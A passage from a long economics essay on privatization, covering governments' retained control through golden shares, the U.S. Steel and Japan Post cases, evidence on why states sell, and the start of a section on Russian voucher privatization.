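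In a working paper, Bortolotti and Faccio followed 40 of the 42 state-led firms to the end of 2005. The government was still a major shareholder in 34 of them, with 39.33% of the votes on average. Boubakri, Cosset and Guedhami (2003), however, found in *Postprivatization Corporate Governance* that governments give up control over time. Bortolotti and Faccio attribute the disagreement to the other study's counting only direct shareholdings.

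A 2004 European Commission survey, cited by Oxera, found golden shares and similar rights in 141 companies across the European Union, even after governments had abolished many of them. Bortolotti and Faccio's sample also has 141 firms, but this is a coincidence. No later count seems to combine chains of ownership with golden shares, so it is hard to say whether 62.4% would be too high or too low today.

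### Does the remaining control do harm?

If politicians use their remaining power to win voters' support at a firm's expense, as Shleifer and Vishny's model implies, investors should pay less for the firm. Bortolotti and Faccio tested this in the working paper by comparing each firm's market-to-book ratio, the stock-market value of its shares divided by their value in the accounts, with that of a similar private firm. Golden shares did not reduce the ratio, and firms in which the state had more shareholder votes had higher ratios.

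They traced part of this to bailouts. Between 1996 and 2000, governments bailed out 14.29% of the firms they still controlled and 6.52% of the others. Investors may therefore have been paying for the expectation that the state would rescue the firm (a soft budget constraint). If so, a high share price is no sign of good management, and taxpayers bear the cost.

The result is also fragile. The whole sample included only 13 bailouts, and in the figures for 2000 alone the link between state votes and value was not statistically significant. The version that Bortolotti and Faccio published in 2008 leaves out the valuation tests and reports a link in the opposite direction, with governments keeping fewer votes in the more highly valued firms.

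Studies of golden shares alone are less favourable. Oxera describes a study by Anthony Boardman and Claude Laurin of 99 firms privatized between 1980 and 1995. Over three years, shareholders in firms with a golden share earned 53 to 62 percentage points less than shareholders in otherwise similar firms. The gap is so large that the firms probably also differed in ways the study did not capture. According to a summary by CFA Institute (2013), *Government ownership and corporate governance* (Borisova, Brockman and colleagues, 2012) found golden shares bad for the quality of governance in European Union firms. Oxera's own six case studies were inconclusive. Two of the companies, the Portuguese cement maker Cimpor and the British airport operator BAA, did better than comparable firms.

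The evidence on takeovers is much stronger. When Britain privatized its 12 regional electricity companies in 1990, it kept a golden share in each that barred anyone from holding 15% or more. All 12 golden shares expired on 31 March 1995. Share prices hardly moved that day because the date had been public for years, but bidders had already begun to act. In December 1994 the conglomerate Trafalgar House announced a bid for Northern Electric, whose shares rose 10% more than the market that day. Within two years of the expiry, other companies had bought or merged with all but one of the 12, and seven of the buyers were American.

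The golden shares had evidently kept buyers away, as intended. Oxera could not tell whether the companies performed better in the long run under their new owners. The government still had some influence over who owned them, since it blocked bids for two of the companies in April 1996.

### Europe's court and what replaced golden shares

The European Commission argued that golden shares broke the European Union's treaty, which guarantees that capital can move freely between member states. The breach was easy to see in Portugal, which capped foreign shareholdings, but less obvious when a cap applied to everyone. An investor with 1% of a company may never notice a 15% cap, but a company that wants to run the firm will invest elsewhere. Small shareholders then lose the chance to sell to a bidder, who would usually pay well above the market price.

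The European Court of Justice largely agreed. It ruled against Italy in 2000, against Portugal and France in 2002, and against Britain's golden share in BAA in 2003. In a Belgian case, it accepted that a secure energy supply could justify a veto if the veto was narrow and courts could review its use. Later, in the Volkswagen case, it held that a government's special rights could restrict investment even if it had never used them.

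Governments have since turned to laws that let them screen foreign investors. By the end of 2024, 24 of the 27 EU member states had such laws, according to the European Corporate Governance Institute (ECGI). In December 2025, negotiators provisionally agreed to make screening compulsory in all of them. A government can use these laws across whole industries without holding any special share. The laws help it keep out foreign buyers, but they don't help it stop an existing owner from closing a plant.

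Golden shares are also returning. China's government took them in the technology companies Alibaba and Tencent in 2023. ECGI's *Shareholder Rights and Economic Sovereignty* (2026), a summary of a London meeting of investors, officials and academics, refers to their "renewed legitimacy".

### The golden share in U.S. Steel

European governments mostly kept golden shares in firms they had once owned. The American government got its golden share in U.S. Steel without having sold any shares, when Nippon Steel bought the company for nearly $15 billion in 2025. The government has vetoes over plants and jobs, and it can also block cuts in promised investment, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025).

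The company's charter requires the written consent of Donald Trump, by name, while he is president. Under any other president, the power passes to the Treasury and Commerce departments. The White House said the share belonged to whoever was president, but Spotlight PA (2025) pointed out that the wording is specific to Trump. The golden share is also perpetual, so someone in Washington will have to decide to end it. Britain's golden shares in the electricity companies lapsed without any minister having to give them up.

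The U.S. government kept U.S. Steel's Granite City plant running in September 2025 by threatening to use its golden share. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick telephoned the chief executive and said Trump would invoke the share, and the company changed its plans within days (Paoli, 2025, *Trump is already wielding his ‘golden share’ authority at U.S. Steel*). In November, Trump delegated his veto powers to William Kimmitt, an under secretary at the Commerce Department (Trump, 2025, *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*), so an official now has the continuing job of overseeing the company.

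The golden share may also be gaining supporters. The United Steelworkers union opposed both the takeover and the golden share in 2025. When it negotiated a new contract in 2026, the government's veto already gave its members some protection against losing their jobs to plants abroad, which a union would normally have to bargain for. Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026) also reports that the company can still move work to non-union plants inside the United States, and that it may be slower to agree to higher wages because it cannot easily cut investment if the economy weakens. But if steelworkers come to rely on the veto, their union may resist a future president who wants to give it up.

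## Do budget strain, inefficiency and foreign competition make states sell?

Governments often keep a veto after selling shares, but economists can count sales far more easily than vetoes. *The International Monetary Fund and the Global Spread of Privatization* (Brune, Garrett and Kogut, 2004) counts more than 8,000 sales of state assets between 1985 and 1999, worth over $1.1 trillion in 1985 dollars. The usual explanations for these sales are that governments ran short of money, state firms wasted it, and foreign competition exposed the waste.

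### Selling to raise cash

A government that can't borrow can still raise money by selling a firm, but the sale doesn't necessarily make it richer. Suppose a state firm earns 5 a year and the government pays 5% interest on its debt. A buyer who expects the same profits will pay about 100. If the government uses that money to repay debt, it saves about 5 a year in interest, the same amount it gave up in profits.

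| Sale | Price | Interest saved each year | Profit given up each year | Yearly gain to the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair price | 100 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Hurried sale at a discount | 80 | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| Buyer who can raise profits to 7 | 120 | 6 | 5 | +1 |
| Firm that loses 5 a year, given away | 0 | 0 | −5 | +5 |

*Privatisation Around the World* (Bortolotti, Fantini and Siniscalco, 2001) makes the same point in a footnote, but adds that governments short of money tend to prefer certain cash now to uncertain dividends later. Accounting rules can also encourage sales. The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 set a debt target of 60% of GDP for countries that wanted to join the euro. The target counted a government's debts but not its assets, so a sale at a fair price helped a country meet it without making the state any richer. Italy, with debt of about 105% of GDP in 1992, had made only scattered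 sales in the 1980s, but then raised $101 billion in eight years.

In India the sums favoured selling. Nandini Gupta, an economist writing in Roland's *Privatization* (2008), reports that the government's investments in state firms in the 1990s returned 3.4% a year in dividends, while the debt that paid for them cost more than 10%. On those figures, India could have sold the firms for about a third of what it had put in, repaid debt and been no worse off each year. (Dividends leave out profits that the firms kept, so the true break-even price was probably higher.)

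Bortolotti and colleagues tested whether debt leads to sales in 34 countries from 1977 to 1999. They estimated both whether a country sold anything in a given year and how much it sold. Debt averaged 56.5% of GDP in years with a sale and 45.0% in years without one. Debt still predicted sales after they controlled for national income, growth, politics and the stock market, but the effect was small. Their coefficients imply that an extra ten points of debt raised the chance of a sale in a given year by about two percentage points at most. Among OECD countries alone, the coefficient was roughly ten times as large. The Maastricht rules may explain some of that gap, but its size also makes the estimate look unstable.

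Having a market for the shares mattered more than debt. Stock markets were worth 50% of GDP in years with a sale and 27% in other years. By the same coefficients, that gap contributed five or six times as much to the likelihood of a sale as the gap in debt did. Later figures fit this pattern. *Size and Impact of Privatisation* (Megginson, Netter and Chahyadi, 2005) reports that worldwide proceeds fell from $180 billion in 2000 to less than $50 billion in 2003. Share prices had crashed, while governments' need for cash had not fallen by as much as the proceeds.

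In the full sample, debt did not predict how much money a government raised or what percentage of the shares it sold. This agrees with Bortolotti and Faccio's finding that debt has little to do with how much control a government keeps. Governments offered shares in 617 companies to the public over the period and sold a majority of the shares in only 30% of them.

### What the IMF added

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments in financial trouble and attaches conditions, which since the 1980s have often included privatization. Brune and colleagues compared what 96 countries owed the IMF in 1980–84 with the value of the state assets they sold over the next fifteen years. Countries sold about 50 cents more in assets for each dollar they owed. World Bank loans, which came with looser conditions, had no such effect.

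The budget deficit also mattered, but less reliably. Each extra percentage point of GDP in the early deficit was associated with additional sales worth 0.3% of GDP over the fifteen years, when total sales averaged 9.6% of GDP per country. This effect disappeared in year-by-year data, and the IMF effect held in that data only for the 1990s, when the Fund was pressing harder for privatization.

IMF debt may lead to more sales simply because the Fund made governments sell. Brune and colleagues prefer another explanation, that investors trusted governments under IMF supervision and so paid more for the same firms. Their main evidence is that IMF debt raised revenue a lot but hardly raised the number of sales. They read their estimate as 0.07 of a sale for each extra point of GDP owed. But in a negative binomial model, which they used, a coefficient of 0.068 normally means 7% more sales, or about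 five for the average country. Revenue rose by about 5% for the average country. If the number of sales rose about as fast as revenue, there is no higher price to explain, and pressure from the IMF looks like the simpler explanation.

They also compare Ghana with Nigeria. In the 1990s Ghana owed the IMF an average of 9.3% of its GDP and sold assets worth 21.6% of its 1985 GDP. Nigeria owed the IMF nothing and sold assets worth 4.2% of its 1985 GDP. Its privatisation programme stalled in 1994, the year it left all IMF programmes. Nigeria had the larger budget deficit, so a shortage of money alone was not enough to make a state sell. However, most of Ghana's privatisation revenue came from a single company, Ashanti Goldfields, and a country without a large gold mine might have sold much less, closer to Nigeria's share.

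Sales under IMF conditions may also weaken the people who would resist later sales. Angin and Naqvi (2024) argue in *Winner Takes All?* that privatization makes it harder for unions to organise and disrupt production, which lowers workers' share of national income.

### Why state firms can keep losing money

State firms can keep losing money when the government covers their losses, as it did for Japan's coal mines after the Second World War. The Hungarian economist János Kornai coined the term "soft budget constraint" for this. Much of the harm comes from managers expecting to be rescued.

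Suppose a firm loses 20 a year, and closing it would cost the government the equivalent of 50 in severance pay and lost votes. Each year, paying the 20 looks cheaper than closing the firm. The manager could cut the loss to 5 by dismissing surplus staff, but that would make enemies, and the government will cover the loss anyway. The manager has no reason to believe a minister who threatens to stop paying.

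Selling the firm makes the threat more believable, because private shareholders now bear the losses. But governments rescue private firms too, though less often than firms they still control, according to Bortolotti and Faccio's figures. *Opportunistic privatization* (2023) models a worse possibility, in which politicians sell a firm around an election and then subsidize the new managers to run it in ways that win votes. Such bargains are easy to strike where institutions are weak and corruption is common, so the waste continues after the sale.

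If inefficiency makes governments sell firms, they presumably expect private owners to run them better. *From State to Market* (Megginson and Netter, 2001) surveys the research on whether private owners do. Many of the studies compare a firm's profits and efficiency in the years before and after its sale. Megginson and Netter conclude that privatization "works" in most settings, and that firms become more efficient and more profitable.

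This kind of comparison can't show what would have happened without the sale. The firm might have improved anyway in a growing economy, or the government might have improved it before selling it. Brune and colleagues cite a study by Kathryn Dewenter and Paul Malatesta, who found that firms did better in the three years before their sale, as governments prepared them for it, and afterwards did no better than other firms. A government that can improve a firm to sell it could in principle improve it without selling it, though apparently it did so only because a sale was planned.

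Bangladesh's jute mills are a cleaner test because the government chose which ones to privatize by who had owned them before nationalisation, not by how well they were doing. It privatized 31 of its 62 mills in 1982, and the economists V. Bhaskar and Mushtaq Khan compared them with the mills the state kept. Privatization cut clerical and managerial jobs by 32% and permanent manual jobs by 7%, while temporary manual jobs rose by 24%. If the state had been hiring to relieve poverty, the surplus workers should have been mostly manual workers, who had the fewest other opportunities. They were mostly office staff, which suggests that politicians were giving jobs to people with influence.

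Even good evidence that private owners waste less does not show that waste causes governments to sell. Brune and colleagues point out that most of the research on performance appeared in the 1990s, after many governments had started selling. These dates don't fit the claim, made in an earlier version of *From State to Market*, that the research was a main reason why countries privatized.

Fixing inefficiency may not require a full sale either. Between 1991 and 1999 India sold minority stakes in 41 state firms and kept control of all of them. Gupta's chapter in Roland reports that each ten-percentage-point cut in the state's shareholding raised a firm's annual sales by 13% and its profits by 10%. She attributes this to the share price, which lets outsiders judge the managers. A government that can get such gains while keeping control has less reason to give it up.

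### The firms India sold first

Dinc and Gupta (2011), in *The Decision to Privatize*, found that India's government was likely to sell profitable firms and those with lower wage bills early. If losses drove sales, it would have sold the worst performers first. Budget strain explains this pattern better than inefficiency does, because selling a profitable firm raises more cash and a firm with a small wage bill has fewer workers to protest. But profit is a poor measure of efficiency. Some of India's most profitable state firms were in oil, power and telecommunications, where a firm with little competition can waste a great deal and still make money.

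Local politics had a large effect on when firms were sold. Dinc and Gupta compared firms' locations with national parliamentary election results and found that sales came later where the ruling party faced strong opposition, presumably because layoffs could cost it seats. In an early version of their estimates, the privatization rate for a firm in Tamil Nadu, where the ruling party and its allies had won every seat, was more than four times that for a firm in Himachal Pradesh, where the two sides had split the seats evenly.

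They also identified the cabinet minister responsible for each firm in each year. The government sold no firm whose main operations were in that minister's home state. The strength of this evidence depends on how many such firms there were. If there were 20, each with a one in ten chance of sale, there would be about a 12% chance that none were sold by luck alone. But the finding agrees with the rest of the study, and with Shleifer and Vishny's model, in which politicians value a firm for the jobs it lets them give out.

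The prime minister at the time, Atal Behari Vajpayee, acknowledged this: "We'll not reform if there [is] a political cost to pay." His government nevertheless gave private owners control of about a dozen firms between 2000 and 2004, more than any Indian government before or since. The next government announced that it would keep profitable firms, so the order of sales that Dinc and Gupta found does not always hold.

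India's public accounts had shown state firms' losses for years. More than half of the national government's firms lost money in the 1990s, and its manufacturing firms spent twice as large a share of sales on wages as private ones did. Yet Sané (2022), in *Privatization in India*, counts only 13 sales that transferred control between 1991 and 2022. She attributes this to a lack of belief in private enterprise. Ministers thought state firms needed more freedom from officials rather than new owners, and budget speeches treated share sales mainly as a source of revenue. From 1991 to 2005, the government raised 476 billion rupees from these sales, against targets totaling 968 billion.

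### What foreign rivals change

A state firm with no competitors can pass the cost of its surplus staff on to its customers. Once the government lets in imports or foreign companies, those customers can leave, and the firm makes a loss that taxpayers must cover. Foreign competition therefore works largely by exposing inefficiency and straining the state's budget.

European Union law adds to the pressure to sell. It does not limit how many firms a member state may own, but it restricts subsidies that distort competition within the single market, and the European Commission can order a government to recover illegal aid. These rules are, in effect, an outside attempt to harden a soft budget constraint. From the 1990s the Union also opened national monopolies in air travel, telecommunications and electricity to rivals. A government that can neither keep competitors out nor freely cover losses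 has much less reason to own an airline. Neither cross-country study measured the effect of the subsidy rules.

Brune and colleagues found that countries with more imports and exports did not sell more of their state firms. Even at the upper end of the margin of error, a country whose trade was larger by 50% of GDP would have sold only about 0.1% of GDP more each year, compared with an average of roughly 0.6%. But total trade is a crude measure of the competition state firms face. A country can import all its cars and still have only one telephone company, and telephone companies were among the largest firms that governments sold.

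Governments also respond to what other governments do. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett, in *Introduction*, the opening article of a symposium on the spread of liberal policies, propose four ways in which one country's choices affect another's:

- Coercion, as when a lender makes privatization a condition of a loan.
- Competition, as when a country sells its telephone company because its neighbours are attracting investors by selling theirs.
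- Learning, as when officials see that a sale abroad went well.
- Emulation, as when officials copy a policy because respected countries have adopted it, whether or not it worked.

Privatization spread slowly at first and then very fast, which any of the four explanations could produce. Good evidence arrived late, which counts against learning, at least for the governments that sold in the 1980s. Coercion has the best support because of the IMF results, but it can't explain why Britain, France and Japan sold a great deal, since they owed the IMF nothing in those years.

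### When rivalry strengthens control

A government can also respond to foreign competition by keeping it out. Anusha Chari and Gupta, in work that Gupta's chapter in Roland summarises, found that India was much less likely to let foreign investors into an industry that contained profitable state firms with a lot of capital. State ownership there reduced competition, so a researcher who found little foreign competition alongside many state firms could easily mistake the effect for the cause.

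A government can also respond to foreign competition by keeping its firms and building them up into national champions, companies that it backs against foreign rivals. In 1997 India picked nine of its best state firms, including its main oil, steel and power companies, and promised to help them become "global giants". It gave them more freedom to invest and borrow but did not offer to sell them.

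In defence, states have a stronger reason to keep control, because a cheaper foreign supplier may belong to a possible enemy. Low-priced Russian fuel helped to ruin the American enrichment company USEC, and the US government later paid to rebuild the industry. In 2021 India announced that it would sell or close its state firms outside four strategic sectors, one of which covers atomic energy, space and defence, according to The India Forum's *India's Privatisation Drive* (2021).

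### Three pressures at once

In 1991 India had a budget deficit of 10% of GDP and enough foreign currency for about two weeks of imports. That year the government cut trade barriers, opened protected industries to private firms, declared that state firms had become a burden, and began selling shares in them. Because all this happened in the same year, it is hard to tell whether debt, inefficiency or foreign competition led to the sales. The causes are also hard to separate in Western Europe, where the Maastricht debt target and the opening of the single market both came in the early 1990s.

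Budget strain, inefficiency and foreign competition often occur together, which makes it hard for a regression to separate their effects. Sales also affect their supposed causes, because they reduce debt and enlarge the stock market. Bortolotti and colleagues used the previous year's figures to limit this problem, but concede that this is only a partial solution. The results could still be misleading if a government plans its sales several years ahead.

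Dinc and Gupta compare firms within India. These firms all face the same national debt and mostly the same trade policy, so the evidence on the effect of local politics is stronger than the cross-country evidence on the effect of debt. But this method can't explain why India began selling in 1991 rather than 1981.

Both cross-country studies stop in 1999. Since the 2008 crisis, high debt has looked like a weaker reason to sell, at least for governments that can still borrow. The United States and Britain took on large debts in the crisis and spent some of the money on bank shares. The US government has bought stakes in dozens more companies since 2025 while running large deficits. But Greece and Portugal could no longer borrow normally, and they gave up their golden shares in return for rescue loans. Governments seem to be forced to give up control when lenders refuse to lend to them, and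 the ratio of debt to GDP is a poor guide to when that will happen.

Known inefficiency has been no more effective at making states sell. In the year and a half after its 2021 announcement, India sold control of only one firm, Air India. Foreign competition may now even lead states to buy firms. In the 1990s it was mostly an argument for selling them, but American officials now give competition with China as a reason to buy. The growing number of state-owned firms among the world's 500 largest is probably due in large part to the rise of Chinese companies, the rivals that other governments now have in mind.

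## Can a change of government undo a privatization?

An Indian government sold control of about a dozen firms between 2000 and 2004, then lost the next election, and its successor almost stopped selling. Elections can also speed up an exit from state control, as the 1946 American election did for price controls. Whether an election slows or speeds up the exit depends on which groups the winners rely on, and that can change even when the same party stays in power. Both kinds of change have affected Japan's post office since 2005.

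### Koizumi against the postmasters

In 2005 Japan's state-owned post office held more savings than any other institution in the world. Its savings accounts and life insurance came to roughly ¥350 trillion (over $3 trillion), about a quarter of Japanese households' financial assets. For decades governments had lent this money to road builders and other public bodies, and the post office also bought huge amounts of government debt.

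Japan's local postmasters were a political force. About 19,000 of them ran small post offices, often in buildings their families owned, and the job had often passed from father to son. They knew nearly everyone in the district and brought in votes for the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), the conservative party that had governed Japan for most of the previous fifty years. Civil-service rules barred them from campaigning, so retired postmasters and relatives did much of it for them.

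Prime Minister Junichiro Koizumi, the leader of Japan's Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), wanted to privatize the post office. In July 2005 the lower house passed his bills by 233 votes to 228, with 37 LDP members voting against them. The upper house rejected the bills in August. Koizumi could not dissolve the upper house, so he dissolved the lower one, refused to endorse the 37 rebels and ran new candidates against them. The LDP won 296 of the 480 seats in the election, and parliament passed the bills in October.

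By Olson's reasoning, the postmasters should have won, because each had a livelihood at stake and the average saver had very little. Koizumi overcame their advantage by making the post office the main issue of a national election, which let people with only a slight interest in it decide the matter in one day. Many of them probably liked his defiance of his own party more than they liked privatization, which would help explain why the policy was so easy to weaken later.

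### A freeze, a compromise and a new floor

In October 2007 Japan's post office became a holding company, Japan Post Holdings, that owned a bank, a life insurer and two postal firms. Its company history, *新「日本郵政グループ」の発足・上場*, describes how parliament has since changed the rules on selling the shares. The table also includes the latest law.

| Law | State's shares in the holding company | Holding company's shares in the bank and insurer |
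|---|---|---|
| 2005 act | Keep over one third, sell the rest as early as possible | Sell all by 30 September 2017 |
| 2009 freeze | No sales | No sales |
| 2012 amendment | Keep over one third, sell the rest as early as possible | Aim to sell all, with no deadline |
| 2026 amendment | Keep over one third | Keep over one third for the time being |

In Japan a shareholder with more than a third of the votes can block a merger or a change to a company's charter. Even Koizumi's law therefore left the state a veto at the holding company. But the law would have ended the holding company's ownership of the bank and the insurer, which had nearly all the money.

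The state had not sold any shares in Japan Post when the LDP lost power in 2009. The new coalition included a small party that rebels against postal privatization had founded, and its leader, Shizuka Kamei, became the minister for postal reform. Parliament banned share sales that December. The coalition then tried to replace Koizumi's 2005 privatization act, which a draft outline from the Cabinet Secretariat lists first among the laws to repeal. The lower house passed the new bills in May 2010 after one committee session. The prime minister resigned within days, the parliamentary session ended before the bills became law, and in July the coalition lost its upper-house majority. A second set of bills then sat in parliament for over a year with hardly any debate.

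The earthquake and tsunami of March 2011 helped end the deadlock. Parliament decided to pay for part of the rebuilding by selling the state's shares in Japan Post Holdings, but the freeze made that sale illegal. The government also needed opposition votes to pass legislation. In March 2012 it agreed with the LDP and a third party, Komeito, to lift the freeze and amend the 2005 act instead of repealing it. As part of the compromise, the amended act replaced the 2017 deadline for selling the bank and insurer with a requirement that the holding company sell them as early as possible, taking account of their condition and the effect on postal services. It also extended the duty to serve the whole country, which had applied to mail, to include basic savings and insurance.

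The LDP returned to power that December and began the sales. In November 2015 the holding company, the bank and the insurer all listed in Tokyo on the same day, with 11% of each on offer for ¥1.44 trillion in total. The state's stake in the holding company fell to about 57% by March 2021, and another sale that October took it close to the legal minimum. The holding company was slower to reduce its own stakes in the bank and the insurer. Its share of the votes fell to 49.9% at the insurer in 2021 and at the bank in June 2025. After that, the bank no longer needed official authorisation for some decisions and only had to notify the government of new kinds of business (Japan Post Holdings, 2025).

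Ten days before the bank reached that point, the LDP and two other parties had introduced a bill to limit further sales. It did not pass that year, but a similar one became law on 19 June 2026. According to Jiji Press's *Japan Postal Privatization Revision Clears Diet* (2026), the holding company must keep more than a third of both the bank and the insurer for the foreseeable future. The law also creates a subsidy of about ¥65 billion a year for the post office network, funded partly by dividends on the state's own shares. If the state sells those shares, it will have to replace that income, so the network's defenders now have a reason to oppose a sale. The rating agency JCR notes that the government must also consider merging the holding company with the mail company within two years.

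At these legal minimums, the state would have a claim on only about 11% of the bank's profits (a third of a third), but a third of the votes by Bortolotti and Faccio's weakest-link method. The state also has other powers, and in June 2026 the holding company still needed a minister's approval for its choice of directors (Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *Approval of the Resolution Regarding the Appointment of Directors at Japan Post*, 2026).

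Koizumi's own party therefore led the retreat from his policy. The postmasters had returned to supporting the LDP. A former head of their association won about 429,000 votes as an LDP candidate in the 2013 upper-house election and about 600,000 in 2019. The postmasters' support seems to explain the direction of policy better than which party governed.

The 2026 law also has a respectable argument behind it. In fiscal 2022 the mail business made its first operating loss since privatization, and in many villages the post office is one of the last public services left. The country still has about 24,000 post offices, as many as before privatization, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' white paper, *令和8年版 情報通信白書* (2026). But a subsidy can keep a village post office open without giving the state a hold on a bank. The law provides both, which suggests that its supporters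 wanted more than the service.

Competitors of the bank and the insurer objected. The life insurance workers' federation, 生保労連 (2025), argued that consumers would keep trusting the insurer because of the state behind it. The credit cooperatives' association, 全国信用組合中央協会, complained in *郵政民営化法改正法の成立について* (2026) that the path to full privatization was now unclear. Both groups were defending their own business, but it is true that the 2026 law does not set a date or an end point for privatization.

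### What Indian investors expected in 2004

*Testing Limits to Policy Reversal* (Dastidar, Fisman and Khanna, 2007) uses an election upset in India to study at what stage of a sale investors stop worrying about the next election. In May 2004, polls and exit polls predicted that the governing Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), which had an ambitious programme of sales, would win again. The Congress party won instead, but it needed the support of the communists, who wanted to abolish the ministry in charge of the sales. The main share index fell 6% on 14 May and another 11% on the next trading day, then recovered by 9% over two days as Manmohan Singh, a reformer, emerged as prime minister.

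The BJP government had published lists of the firms it meant to sell and the firms it was studying. Dastidar and colleagues counted a sale as complete once the state held less than 26%, because in India a shareholder with more than a quarter of the votes can block major resolutions. All the firms already had some private shareholders and therefore a share price. The last column adjusts for each firm's industry, size and home state.

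| Stage at the election | Firms | Average change in share price, 14–19 May | Change relative to private firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale complete | 6 | −8.6% | −1.2% (not significant) |
| Chosen for sale | 11 | −11.6% | −3.5% |
| Under study | 14 | −15.7% | −7.5% |
| No plan to sell | 30 | −9.6% | −1.7% (not significant) |

Share prices fell about half as much for the firms already chosen for sale as for the firms under study. The opposite would be expected, since investors had presumably pushed up the chosen firms' prices in the hope of better management.

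Dastidar and colleagues explain this with a simple formula. Let q be the chance that a firm will pass to private control, P its value if it does and G its value if the state keeps control. The share price then reflects

V = qP + (1 − q)G.

An election can change all three terms. If investors had expected the new government to interfere more, P or G would have fallen, and so would the share prices of firms whose sale was complete or had never been planned. Those prices hardly moved relative to private firms' prices, so the falls among firms whose sale was planned but not complete must come mostly from q.

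Suppose a firm is worth 120 in private hands and 100 under state control. If the chance of sale drops from 90% to 70%, its price falls from 118 to 114, or 3.4%. If the chance drops from 60% to 20%, the price falls from 112 to 104, or 7.1%. These chances are invented, but the resulting falls are close to the real ones. Investors apparently thought the election had hurt the prospects of a firm under study about twice as much as those of a firm already chosen for sale. An earlier draft, *Limits to Policy Reversal* (2006), describes this as a "point of no return".

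Being chosen for sale was probably not enough to protect a firm's share price. Shares in chosen firms that had not cut staff since 2002 fell at least as far as shares in firms still under study. Among the chosen firms, each extra 1% cut in the workforce went with a return 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points higher. Layoffs are the part of a sale that loses votes, so once the old government has made them, the new one has less to gain by stopping the sale. Dastidar and colleagues' main result barely changed when they allowed for local politics, which Dinc and Gupta found to affect the timing of sales.

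This evidence comes from only 25 firms, and the layoffs were not random. On average, the firms under study had shed slightly more staff than the chosen firms (8.2% against 7.2%), and the order reverses only after statistical adjustments.

The investors were too hopeful. More than three years later, the new government had not privatized any of the 25 firms, despite the layoffs and the firms' place on the list.

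Completed sales have lasted much better. Dastidar and colleagues point out that the French Socialists left their predecessors' privatizations in place after 1988, as Labour did in Britain after 1997. Reversing a sale also costs far more than stopping one. Japan's 2009 freeze required no compensation because there were no outside shareholders. Buying back the 11% of each company that investors held would have cost about ¥1.7 trillion at the prices of the first trades in November 2015. For most governments, a privatization probably becomes irreversible when private owners take control, not when it is promised.

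### Can a government buy its own opposition?

A government that expects to lose power might try to make its privatizations harder to reverse. In *Machiavellian Privatization* (2002), Bruno Biais and Enrico Perotti modelled a right-wing government that does this by turning voters into shareholders. Suppose a left-wing government would give a middle-income voter benefits worth 300 but reduce the value of each privatized share by 20. With 10 shares she would lose 200 and still vote for the left, but with 20 she would lose 400 and vote for the right.

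In this model, a voter will not buy extra shares to sway an election, because her own vote is very unlikely to decide it. A government that wants share ownership to change how people vote therefore has to sell the shares cheaply enough to tempt her, and limit how many each buyer can have so that richer investors do not take them all.

The Japan Post flotation was similar. The finance ministry reserved 95% of the domestic offer for individuals, and the shares opened 16% to 33% above the offer price. According to figures in Japan Post Holdings' history, the buyers gained about ¥257 billion, or 18% of what they had paid. But the motive was different. An upper-house committee had asked for wide ownership in 2012, when the LDP was in opposition.

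The new shareholders were also a weak defence against reversal. In March 2016 about 574,000 individuals held shares in the holding company, in a country with roughly 100 million voters. Together they owned only about 6% of it, and the average holding was worth around ¥650,000 at the offer price. There were about as many of these shareholders as votes for the postmasters' candidate in 2019, but the postmasters were organised and had much more at stake. By March 2021 the number of individuals with shares in the bank had fallen by 29%. Nothing suggests that shareholders resisted the 2026 law much, but it took no shares from them, so they had less reason to fight it than the voter in Biais and Perotti's model would have.

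Neither case fully tests the theory. Japan's freeze came before there were any shareholders to object. India's BJP sold stakes in six companies in the two months before it lost the 2004 election, but it did so to meet a budget target, and few Indian voters owned shares.

Perotti had earlier considered the opposite worry, that the government itself will exploit the new owners once it has their money. In *Credible Privatization* (1995) he argued that selling gradually can reassure them. Suppose that capping a firm's prices would be worth 30 to politicians and cut the firm's value by 40. A government that has sold every share gains 30 by imposing the cap. One that still owns 80% would lose 32 on its own shares, more than the 30 it would gain, so it doesn't impose the cap. A government that plans to exploit the firm would rather sell everything at once, so investors can take a slow sale as a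 sign of good intentions.

Japan fits this model's warning better than its reassurance. In fiscal 2026 Japan Post Bank has to pay about ¥274 billion towards the post office network. The money goes to the mail company, which the holding company owns outright, but outside investors own half of the bank and so bear half of the cost. The bank does use the post office counters, and it paid commissions for them before this scheme existed. Still, the state now bears only about a sixth of the cost through its shares in the bank, down from all of it before the flotation.

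Gradual selling in Perotti's model also depends on private owners taking control at the start, with the state as a passive investor. Japan and India instead sold shares in small amounts while the state stayed in charge, so each new government could stop the sales before control had passed to private owners.

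## Who gains control when a state lets go quickly?

In the early 1990s, Russia and Czechoslovakia transferred thousands of firms to private owners within about three years, much faster than Japan or India did. They used mass privatization, which means distributing shares to the whole population for almost nothing instead of looking for a buyer for each firm.

### Why the reformers hurried

Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny (1993), in *Privatizing Russia*, argued for privatizing quickly while the Russian programme was still running. They were hardly neutral, since Boycko advised Anatoly Chubais, the minister in charge, and Shleifer led a team of foreign advisers. Their argument builds on Shleifer and Vishny's model, in which a firm gets subsidies for keeping surplus workers. Privatization makes this bargain more expensive, because private owners lose profit on every surplus worker. It also lets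 the government close the ministry that used to give the firm orders.

People who gain from the bargain will resist privatization, and a slow programme gives them time to organize. A fast programme builds support for the reformers by giving nearly everyone something early, while a slow one gives the public little to defend. Boycko and colleagues thought privatization in eastern Europe already faced so many obstacles that deliberate delay would stop it altogether.

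The other reason for privatizing quickly was theft. In *Let's Get Privatization Right This Time Around* (The Moscow Times, 2010), a former adviser to the programme recalls that managers had used a 1988 law on cooperatives to move state firms' assets into their own companies. If this was common, delaying privatization would not have protected state property.

### Vouchers in Russia and Czechoslovakia

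Between October 1992 and January 1993, about 150 million Russians could each collect a voucher from a savings bank for 25 roubles, or roughly five American cents. They could exchange it for shares, put it into an investment fund or sell it.

Each firm first became a joint-stock company with the state holding all the shares. Its managers and workers then chose a package of shares for themselves, and a local auction sold up to about 30% of the firm to people who paid in vouchers. Most bidders handed in their vouchers and received however many shares the auction price gave them. An average firm offered about 11,000 shares and took in 5,300 vouchers, so each voucher bought roughly two shares.

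| Package for managers and workers | Firms choosing it by July 1993 |
|---|---|
| 51% of the shares, with votes, at 1.7 times the July 1992 book value | 77.8% |
| 25% free but without votes, plus 5% for top managers at a nominal price | 21.0% |
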